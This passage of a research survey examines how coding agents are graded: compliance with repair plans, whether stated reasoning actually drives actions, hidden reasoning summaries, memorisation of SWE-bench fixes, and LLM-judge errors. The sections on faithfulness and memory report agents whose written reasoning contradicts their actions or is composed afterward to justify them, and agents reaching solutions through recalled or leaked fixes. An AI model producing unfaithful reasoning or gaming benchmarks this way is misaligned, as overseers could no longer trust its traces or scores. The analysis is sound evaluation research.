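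To test the effect of compliance itself, an experiment would have to make agents follow the plan. Liu, Chen and colleagues come close with a program that monitors agents during a run. If an agent tries to submit a patch without validating it, the program blocks the submission and sends the agent the reason. They tested the program on 86 cases that had shown problems in several earlier runs. The problems disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the resolve rate rose by 11.9% on average. However, the program also warns agents about loops, failed actions and long phases without progress, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the plan.

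Chance variation is a serious problem for all of these comparisons. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, GPT-5 mini got the same outcome every time on 401 of the 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. Depending on the model, between 20% and 43% of tasks therefore had mixed results with no change to the plan, so DeepSeek-V3's gain of five tasks from the reordered plan means little. On its stable tasks, it resolved 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

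Restricting the analysis to stable tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An agent with a 20% chance of resolving a task on any run will fail three times in a row about half the time, which makes the task look stably unresolved. It still has a 20% chance of success on the next run, whatever the plan. The paper lists stable tasks that agents resolved only without a plan (16 for Devstral-small, 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 each for the other two). Some of these results may be due to chance, and running every plan three times would help to identify which ones.

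### When following the plan does harm

GPT-5 mini complied most closely with the plan that left out reproduction, scoring 0.88 in resolved runs and 0.87 in unresolved ones, but it resolved notably fewer tasks than with the standard plan. It had reproduced bugs more consistently without any plan, so the omission seems to have led it to skip the step. A grader who looked only at compliance would have approved of this change. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, although DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls account for part of the harm.

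Following the standard plan can also do harm. The researchers inspected tasks that agents resolved only without a plan. With the plan, the agents had written incorrect reproduction tests and then kept changing the patch to satisfy them. Without it, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, perhaps in some cases because they remembered the fix.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) supports this explanation. It replaced the reproduction step in mini-SWE-agent with each of three specialised test generators in turn, and all three versions resolved fewer issues than the original. The loss is easy to understand when a generated test would still fail after a correct fix, but even valid tests helped little. On the issues where the AssertFlip generator produced a valid test, the agent resolved only two more than the original did. An agent that treats a single test as its target may stop at a partial fix that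 passes it.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran mini-SWE-agent with four newer models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. Depending on the model, the agent started or stopped writing tests as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of tasks resolved changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Comparing models also suggests that writing tests makes little difference. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

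Validation may still be useful. Chen and colleagues' prompts concerned only new test files, so an agent could check its patch with a short command or the existing tests. GPT-5 mini did much worse without a validation phase, which suggests that some kind of check matters, at least for that model. A plan that names one way of checking may therefore be too narrow a standard.

Agents can also follow instructions from a project's own developers without clearly improving their results. Many projects now include a context file, often named AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how to work on the project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), four agents generally followed these instructions, and they tested more and explored more widely. Their runs took more steps and cost more, but their success rates did not change significantly.

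An instruction can still be worth following even if it doesn't help the agent pass tests. A developer who asks for a certain commit format wants that format. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from context files against real commits by coding agents and found average compliance of 59.8%. Most instructions were either always followed or never followed. For instructions like the commit format, compliance directly measures whether developers got what they asked for. The standard repair plan, by contrast, is only a means to a correct patch, so Liu, Dehghan and colleagues recommend using plan compliance to monitor agents and warn against maximising it.

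### What a generic plan leaves out

The standard plan is the same for every bug, which makes it fairer to different designs than the references in RACE-Bench and TRAJEVAL. The timesheet agent, for example, isn't penalized for using an early return instead of `safe_divide`. But the plan doesn't specify what is wrong or where. Suppose another agent reads `report.py`, writes a test that crashes on an empty timesheet, edits `print_report` to hide the error, and runs the test again. It has complied perfectly, but `average_hours([])` still crashes. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues hope that compliance can reveal whether an agent reached its solution by sound reasoning, but an agent can complete all four phases with a wrong diagnosis, or skip one because the bug is obvious. An agent's own plan could be more specific, but it could also be wrong.

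The scores also don't measure how well the agent carries out each phase. Opening one file counts as navigation, and one trivial test counts as validation. A test written before the patch can count as reproduction even if it doesn't reproduce the bug.

Some labels are hard to define. The original Langutory rules count a new test as localization if it comes before the patch and as validation if it comes after. The reordered plan calls for a reproduction test after the patch, where it can differ from a validation test only in its purpose. A program can't distinguish the two from the commands and their order alone.

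## Whether stated reasoning matches what the agent does

An agent's own plan may be a better reference than a generic one, but only if the agent acts on it. Written reasoning is faithful if it is the reasoning that determines what the agent does. It can fall short in three ways, shown here with the timesheet bug:

| Problem | Example | Effect on a grade of the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is absent | The agent inserts the early return without writing anything | Low recall, even if the agent diagnosed the bug correctly |
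| The reasoning contradicts the action | The agent writes that it will run the tests, then submits the patch | Credit for a step the agent never took |
| The reasoning agrees with the action but didn't cause it | The agent settles on the early return, then writes a diagnosis that fits it | Full credit |

A careful reader can find a contradiction in the trace, but only an experiment can show whether a diagnosis led to the decision or was written to fit it.

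### Reasoning that the trace leaves out

Agents leave a lot unwritten. On RACE-Bench, for example, they almost never explained a concept from the request. Reasoning from commercial models may also be missing because the company doesn't release it.

Many current models reason at length before they reply or call a tool. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, no setting returns this raw reasoning from Claude. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return nothing of the reasoning. A third option returns only the short notes that some models write between tool calls. One sample note describes code that never refreshes an expired token and names the file the model will edit. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply isn't a reliable workaround, because several models may refuse.

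| Model | Reasoning that a developer can read |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | None by default, a summary on request |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A summary, if the developer has turned reasoning on |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All of it |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | A summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | All of it |

The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). The entry for the older models o3 and o4-mini comes from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on its full reasoning, which OpenAI did not offer for the models it hosts itself.

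A reasoning summary may be missing even when it was requested. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes this as expected behaviour for o3 under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. This matters for coding agents, whose requests nearly always include tools.

One run can produce different traces, depending on the company and the settings. Suppose a model spends a page comparing an early return with a helper function before it edits `average_hours`. The trace could contain the whole page, a two-sentence summary or only the edit. The patch and the resolve rate would be the same, but recall of the reference plan could be high with the whole page and near zero with only the edit.

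Comparing the written reasoning of agents that use different models is risky. An agent running gpt-oss could seem to plan more thoroughly than one running Claude just because its reasoning is public. Comparing generations of the same model can also mislead, since Claude's visible reasoning changed from a full record to a summary after version 3.7. Developers can adjust how much some models reason, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The fairest comparisons use actions alone, or the same model with the same settings and scaffold.

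### How often thoughts and actions conflict

Bouzenia and Pradel measured contradictions by hand in traces they had collected, 40 each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About 10 of each agent's runs were successful. They used open coding, developing the labels as they read instead of fixing them in advance. They labeled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring items, including each thought and the action that followed it. A thought and an action are aligned if the action follows logically from the thought, as when an agent decides to look at the uses of a function and then searches for its name.

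| Agent | Misaligned steps, all runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

A single conflict between an agent's reasoning and its action can prolong a run. On the bug Compress_13, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued to step 38, even though the correct patch was available at step 6.

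Bouzenia and Pradel also report that 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a misalignment, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. But a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and the failed runs were nearly twice as long (40 steps on average, against 22), which gave them more opportunities for a misalignment.

These results are best treated as historical, because current models may contradict themselves less. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which Bouzenia and Pradel describe as often making trivial mistakes. The labels also depend on how the researchers divided the logs into thoughts and actions. RepairAgent and OpenHands recorded the two separately, but AutoCodeRover did not, so a program treated the text before each tool call as the thought. AutoCodeRover has the highest rate of misalignment, and this step may explain some of it. *Understanding Code Agent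 Behaviour* (2025), another study of coding traces, also warns that extracting thoughts and actions can be subjective.

### Contradictions created by the parser

Errors in extracting a model's decision from its reasoning can be much larger than the real mismatch between its reasoning and its actions. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) compared the decisions in language models' reasoning with the moves they made in Texas Hold'em poker. The apparent rate of contradiction depended mostly on the parser that extracted the decisions from the text.

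| Model | Contradictions, decision taken from free text | Contradictions, decision taken from an explicit tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The free-text parser looked for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. This could be a move the player had rejected, since players often mention several moves before choosing one. For the tag, the prompt told the model to write its decision on a separate line in a fixed format. The free-text parser found a decision in only 51% of Haiku's replies and 76% of Flash-Lite's, compared with 95% and 100% for the tag. It didn't work for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which returns its reasoning in a separate field that the parser didn't read.

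The same mistake is easy to make with code. An agent might write, "The fix belongs in `stats.py`. I could also change `report.py`." If it then edits `stats.py`, a parser that takes the last file mentioned will report a contradiction. The 22% to 26% from the poker study is not an estimate of the error in coding studies, because Bouzenia and Pradel labeled the relationships by hand, and RACE-Bench uses a language model as its summarizer, which should understand such sentences better than a rule that searches for phrases.

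A poker player chooses one of a few moves and makes it at once, but a coding agent may write about work it will do ten steps later. If the agent writes "I will fix this and run the tests" and then opens another file, it may only be postponing the fix. A grader should therefore check the rest of the run before counting a contradiction.

The model writes the tag just before the move, so the two can match even when neither follows from the earlier reasoning. Wang tested for this by having Haiku also write down its estimates and a betting rule. Haiku's move differed from the study's reference move in 653 decisions. In 218 of these (33.4%), Haiku stated reasonable estimates but chose a move that its own rule did not support. Nearly all of these moves were too cautious. A coding agent could likewise write that every edit needs a test, then conclude that its edit is too small to test and submit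 it, in which case its conclusion would match its action but contradict its own rule.

### Plans that agents declare for themselves

Checking a whole plan is harder than checking one decision. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent loop that did not enforce it. The tasks included all 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

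Because the model writes its plan before it starts, the researchers don't have to reconstruct the plan from scattered thoughts. A program removes text that doesn't describe an action, then uses fixed rules to match each remaining step to the agent's actions. The agent passes only if every step that can be scored has a match and the matches are in the planned order, though extra actions are allowed. The timesheet agent planned to reproduce the crash, return 0 for an empty list and run the tests, and it did so in steps 3, 5 and 6, so it would pass. If it had skipped the reproduction, it would fail despite completing the other two steps.

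On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. Gemma's result falls outside the range of 22% to 45% that the abstract gives for three benchmarks. Agents followed longer plans less often. Qwen followed 22.3% of plans with four or five steps and 13.6% of those with six or seven.

These figures may understate how faithfully the agents follow their plans, because one missing step fails the whole plan. If an agent had a 75% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete a five-step plan 24% of the time and a seven-step plan 13% of the time. Qwen's results are therefore about what we would expect if it followed three quarters of its plan, however long the plan is.

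The limit on run length could also lower the scores. Each agent could take at most 24 actions, while the runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared on the same benchmark averaged about 40 steps. An agent still following its plan when it reached the limit would count as having abandoned the plan.

The matching rules are uncertain too. Two people judged whether the agent kept to its plan in 100 runs from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They agreed on 71% of the runs, with a kappa of only 0.35. The program's kappa with each person was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take this as support for the program, but the two people also often disagreed with each other. Nobody checked the program against people on coding tasks, where a step such as "understand the cause" is probably harder to match than "take the mug".

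For a less strict measure, an LLM judge reads the plan and the trace and scores adherence from 0 to 3, where 3 means the agent completed nearly all the important steps. If the agent openly revises its plan, the judge uses the new version. The judge separately scores the plan's quality without seeing what happened next. On ALFWorld, this quality score had almost no relation to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18.

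The researchers also built executors, which are control programs that make the agent work in a particular pattern. Here they measured the share of planned steps that the agent completed on SWE-bench Verified:

| Pattern | DeepSeek: steps completed | DeepSeek: tasks resolved | Qwen: steps completed | Qwen: tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 29.7% | 37.2% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| Plan revised as the work proceeds | 100% | 39.5% | 100% | 23.9% |
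| Plan divided into subgoals | 16.3% | 44.2% | 27.1% | 33.0% |

For both models, the pattern with the lowest completion resolved the most tasks. With fixed plans, DeepSeek completed every step in only 1% of runs but resolved 37% of tasks, so nearly all its successes came from runs with an unfinished plan. Either the agents didn't need most of the steps they planned, or the measure missed steps they carried out. Either way, a low adherence score is poor evidence that a run went wrong.

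### Reasoning that fits the action without causing it

Even perfect agreement between a plan and the actions doesn't show that the agent used the plan. For example, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on web research agents, created training data by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite every thought in recorded runs to explain the action that followed. The new thoughts can't have caused the actions, because they were written afterward. If someone rewrote the thoughts in the timesheet trace this way, a grader would find excellent agreement.

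A model may decide what to do before it writes its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to predict whether a model would call a tool. In some cases the classifier could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the model towards the other choice, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

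Written reasoning may still influence what an agent does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points while it reasoned about its next move in a small grid world, and forced it to choose. Its preferred move settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by about 520 tokens. Early in the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.35, which rose to 0.92 by the end. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted reasoning. The reasoning before the announcement therefore seems to have influenced the move, while the announcement itself usually came too late to cause it.

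### Changing the plan to see whether the action changes

The direct test of whether reasoning causes an agent's actions is to edit the reasoning, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent acts differently. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits checklists and similar structures that a model writes before a decision, so that each edit implies a definite new answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and influences the output.

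For the timesheet agent, the test could go like this:

1. Stop the run after step 2, when the agent has saved its plan.
2. Make a copy in which the plan is to add a helper function, `safe_divide`, and call it from `average_hours`.
3. Continue the run 20 times from the original and 20 times from the copy.
4. Count how often the agent writes a helper.

If the agent writes the code that the edited plan calls for in 2 of the runs with the original plan and 16 of the runs with the edited plan, the plan influenced the code. If the counts are 2 and 3, the plan probably had little effect. Repeating the runs is necessary because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Both plans should also satisfy the issue, because an agent that normally follows its plans might still have a good reason to ignore a wrong fix.

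*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent uses shell-like commands to move log files into an archive, but must not touch locked files. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With the original reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked.

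The result depended on how much of the reasoning the researchers changed. When they edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The models' actions seem to have depended on the reasoning's conclusion about what to do rather than on the individual facts in it. Editing one sentence of a coding agent's reasoning could therefore wrongly suggest that the reasoning has no effect, so a better test changes the plan and everything that supports it.

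The influence also varied between models. In a harder version, the lock changed once during the task, so the agent had to work out its current state. With swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4, while Qwen3.5-9B moved it in only 12 of 303, up from 7.

Both models are small and come from one company, and moving files is much simpler than fixing a bug. The closest evidence from real coding tasks is in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, where agents usually fixed a defect after researchers corrected the false claim linked to it. But a correction also gives the agent new information, so this doesn't prove that the false claim caused the defect. Experiments that change the plan in an agent's instructions don't settle the question either, because the agent didn't write that plan.

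With many commercial models, outside researchers can run only part of this test. Anthropic requires developers to send Claude's reasoning back unchanged between tool calls. When the visible text is omitted, Anthropic's servers restore the original from an encrypted copy and ignore anything a developer writes in its place. A researcher could still edit a plan saved with a to-do tool. But if the agent still made its original fix, the researcher couldn't tell whether it never used its written plans or was following a copy of the plan in its hidden reasoning.

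## Agents that may have seen the reference solution before

An agent's work can match the reference because the model has memorized the developers' solution. Most references come from public pull requests, and language models are trained on public code. Suppose a model's training data included the developers' fix for the timesheet bug. The agent opens `stats.py` at once, creates `util.py`, adds a helper called `safe_divide` and calls it from `average_hours`. It covers every file and function in the reference, although it may not have diagnosed anything. An agent that works out the cause and adds an early return covers only half of those files and functions.

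Remembering the reference solution inflates resolve rates as well as plan scores, but tests can accept any correct patch, so an agent that finds a different solution on its own still passes. Grading against a reference plan rewards matching the details of one solution, such as the name and location of a helper, and remembering the solution is the easiest way to match them.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

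OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults. The audited tasks were all unusually hard and make up 27.6% of the benchmark. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

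The same faults can get into a reference plan, because the plan and the tests come from the same pull request. In sympy-18199, the developers fixed three issues at once, but the task describes only one. A plan based on their patch would include steps for all three, and an agent that knew only the description would have little reason to take the steps for the other two.

Agents can use memory to fill in details that a task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark task.

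OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they remembered:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of django-11099 and wrote out the corrected pattern for valid usernames.
- GPT-5.2 received the identifier of django-11451 and a hint that a missing username shouldn't cause a database query. It produced the developers' exact condition, which also covers a missing password.
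- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines that the developers deleted to fix astropy-13236, including a comment.

The third example is the weakest evidence of a remembered fix, because the deleted lines were already in the old code and the question described the behaviour the developers removed. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how many fixes these models remember.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the project

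*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) measured memory more systematically. It gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no access to the project's files, and asked each model to name one file that needed a change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

| Tasks | Range across models | Average | Average without issues that mention paths or imports |
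|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 60–76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 57–71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects (217) | 43–59% | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects (245) | 46–56% | 50% | 37% |

The averages here come from the values in the paper's charts. The paper's text gives different ranges for the last two rows, including a maximum of 53% for the other projects.

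Informative issue text explains much of the accuracy. An issue may contain an error message that names a module, or mention a class that anyone who knows the project could easily locate. This is probably why models find the right file half the time even on the less exposed tasks. But the issue text doesn't explain why they do better on SWE-bench Verified. When Liang and colleagues removed issues that mentioned file paths or import statements, the average gap between SWE-bench Verified and the other projects grew from 17 to 21 points.

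Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular SWE-bench tasks and also do better on its 12 projects in general. The results support the first claim better than the second, since newer issues from those projects were no easier than issues from elsewhere. Memory may not explain the whole gap. The paper doesn't report the size of the seven other projects, which include the very large PyTorch, and developers may have moved files since the models were trained.

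Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named every file in the fix for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. More than 80% of SWE-bench Verified tasks change only one file, according to *RepoMirage* (2026), so this comparison exaggerates the gap if BeetleBox fixes involve more files. When naming any one of the files was enough, the figures were 73% and 43%.

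Giving the models a list of the project's files reduced the gap further. Claude 3.5 then named at least one correct file for 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 69% of BeetleBox tasks. On issues from January 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks, it did so for 87%. Part of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified may therefore have come from knowing how the projects arrange their files rather than from remembering fixes.

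### Reproducing the developers' code

Models can easily infer file names, so Liang and colleagues also tested whether they could reproduce code. They deleted the functions that the developers had changed and had each model rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appeared in the developers' fixed version. Claude Opus 4 had the highest share, 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects.

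A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so most of this overlap isn't evidence that the model remembered the fix. The researchers also compared the output with the faulty version. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' code was closer to the fixed version than to the faulty one by only about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the difference for OpenAI's models was generally less than 2 points.

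In a third test, the models received only the lines just before each changed passage and continued the code. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of these passages may have been short enough to guess, and the researchers did not run this test on other benchmarks for comparison.

More recent work finds similar signs in newer models. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models each issue in SWE-bench Verified a piece at a time, without access to the project. People then checked the models' answers for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of tasks. These details include the names of affected files and functions, which a model can sometimes infer. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the patch or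 the tests, which is stronger evidence that they had seen them before.

But models don't always memorise public code. *Inquest* (2026) asked a model which files developers had changed to fix 1,000 bugs in public projects. The model never answered correctly when given only an issue number, such as KAFKA-6624, and was correct 1.6% of the time with the issue's title. A single direct question may miss memories that OpenAI's 15 turns of questioning would have drawn out, but exposure clearly varies between projects.

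### Changing the names that a model might recognise

If agents rely on familiarity with a project, they should do worse when its names change. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by renaming the projects' files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues and reordered or rewrote some of the code without changing its behaviour.

| Model | Original tasks resolved | Altered tasks resolved |
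|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop was larger partly because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the other three models by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points each. In more than 80% of the additional actions that the researchers analysed, the models were exploring the project.

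The altered code might just be harder to understand. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini attempt 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. With so few successes, the same relative drop as on SWE-bench Verified would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions is better evidence. It rose by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

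This experiment can't distinguish memory of a fix from general knowledge of a project. A developer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it, and most employers would count knowing the project as a skill.

File names can also lead an agent to the right place without memory or much analysis. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) replaced only the file paths with meaningless codes in 193 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The systems could still search and read the unchanged code. The table shows how often their first choice was a file that the developers changed.

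| System | Real paths | Meaningless codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with search and reading tools | 188 | 188 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the same tools | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless with GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agentless with GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

Agentless failed completely because it narrows the list of files by path before reading any code. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't need the paths, although it could still have recognised the code inside the files.

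### Which references are most exposed

Remembering a fix would affect each kind of process grade differently.

| System | Source of its tasks | Likely effect of remembering the fix |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-Bench | The same 12 projects as SWE-bench | More matching files, functions and steps |
| TRAJEVAL | SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified | Higher precision, because the agent opens fewer irrelevant files |
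| ContextBench | Four existing benchmarks | Higher precision, because the agent reads and declares less irrelevant code |
| AgentLens | SWE-bench Verified | A lower quality score if the agent skips steps that the reference runs took |
| Plan-compliance study | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | Lower compliance if the agent skips reproduction or validation |
| SWE-RPG | Pull requests that no existing benchmark used | Better coverage of requirements that the issue leaves out |

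RACE-Bench, AgentLens and much of TRAJEVAL draw on the most heavily used projects. Liu and colleagues do not discuss training data among the threats to RACE-Bench's validity. Although an agent could have worked out nearly all of the reference steps from the request and tests, it might have remembered them instead. AgentLens has an additional problem because it builds its references from successful runs. If the agents in those runs remembered the fix and skipped the investigation, AgentLens would count their shortcut as good practice.

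SWE-RPG is probably the least exposed, but its projects are public too. A model may have seen any pull request that appeared before its training data ended, even if no benchmark used it. Newer tasks don't remove the risk entirely. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three older models on 580 projects created after the models' reported training cutoffs. Between 12% and 14% of the projects showed strong signs of memorisation, perhaps because new projects often reuse older code. The test used a 5% significance level, so chance alone could account for some of these.

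### Signs of recall in a trace

The most obvious hint that an agent remembered the solution, which sometimes appears in a trace, is that the agent opens the right file before searching for anything. In the original version of django-11999, an agent listed the project's files, ran one targeted search, found the faulty code and finished in 37 actions. After Chen, Yang and colleagues altered the project, the agent took 217 actions to produce the same patch. TRAJEVAL would probably give the longer run much lower search precision, while RACE-Bench could score the two runs almost identically because its score depends heavily on the patch.

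But short searches are common. GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved, according to *RepoMirage*. A short search often has an innocent explanation. The issue may name the file, or the agent may infer the location from a class name.

A detail that appears in the gold patch but not in the issue, the tests or the existing code is stronger evidence. Suppose an agent relies on a remembered fix in 30% of its successful runs, and that the two signs occur at these rates:

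| Sign | Runs that rely on memory | Other runs | Probability of memory if the sign appears | Probability of memory if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file first | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Uses an unexplained detail from the gold patch | 20% | 0.5% | 94% | 26% |

With these invented rates, opening the right file first is weak evidence of memory. The unexplained detail is much stronger evidence, but most runs that rely on memory don't contain one. On RACE-Bench, such details would be harder to find because the agent sees the tests, which often contain names from the developers' solution.

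*ReproBAIT* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild AI tools for biology, combines two checks. An LLM judge looks for several non-obvious details from the original code, ignoring standard choices and anything in the papers that the agent received. A program measures how much of the agent's code matches the original exactly in runs of at least 25 tokens. The researchers warn that the judge's labels can be false positives or false negatives.

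Low similarity to the gold patch doesn't rule out that a model remembers the solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports similarity scores of 0.08 to 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on its refactoring tasks, and treats them as a sign that the models did not simply reproduce the patches. But a model could remember which file to change and what approach to take, then write different code. It would still have an advantage when graded against a reference plan.

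Another method is to run the agent several times in separate sessions and compare its solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) assumes that a model will repeat a solution it remembers but vary one it works out. Simple bugs are a problem for this method, since many agents would independently add `if not entries: return 0` to the timesheet library. In the TRAJEVAL study, successful models nearly always changed the same functions.

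An agent can also find the solution during the run. Gupta and colleagues point out that SWE-bench Pro's test environments may still contain the project's later history, where an ordinary Git command can display the fix. Looking up the fix this way leaves a clear record in the trace, unlike recalling the solution from memory.

When an agent remembers a fix, the only evidence may be in its hidden reasoning. OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's remark about `edit_only`, but an outside researcher might have received only a summary that omitted it. Even an agent that already knows the answer may search the project and reproduce the bug because its instructions require this. A grader could learn more about how much an alignment score depends on familiarity by running the same agent on original and renamed versions of each task, translating the names back, and comparing the scores.

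## Errors made by language models used as judges

An agent's alignment score may depend on an LLM judge, which can accept a wrong match between the agent's reasoning and the reference plan or reject a right one. If the judge makes these mistakes equally often for every agent, the scores shift but the better agent usually stays ahead. The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes them more often for one agent than for another.

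### How unequal errors change a ranking

Suppose agent A resolves 60% of its tasks and agent B resolves 55%. No tests are available, so a judge reads the patches and decides which are correct. It accepts 90% of each agent's correct patches, but it also accepts some incorrect ones.

| Failed patches that the judge accepts | A's judged score | B's judged score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% from both agents | 66% | 63% |
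| 30% from A, 50% from B | 66% | 72% |
| 50% from A, 30% from B | 74% | 63% |

When the judge accepts half of B's failed patches, B's score is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.72, and the weaker agent scores 6 points higher than the stronger one.

With equal error rates, the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3, because the judge accepts a correct patch only 60 percentage points more often than a failed one (0.60 × 5 = 3). The judge's extra leniency toward B adds 9 points to B's score (0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09), which is more than the 3 points B needs to overtake A.

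### Patches from 35 versions of an agent

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether a fixed judge can reliably compare a new version of an agent with the old one. The study used patches from 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings, on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The judges saw the issue and the patch, but not the tests, the agent's name or its trace. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged nearly all of the 8,750 patches. Claude Opus 5.5 became unavailable after judging about 87% of them, so the main results leave it out.

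A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. Because those tests have faults, Li also had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches, giving it the developers' patch and tests but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result on 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests. No human reviewer has labeled these patches yet.

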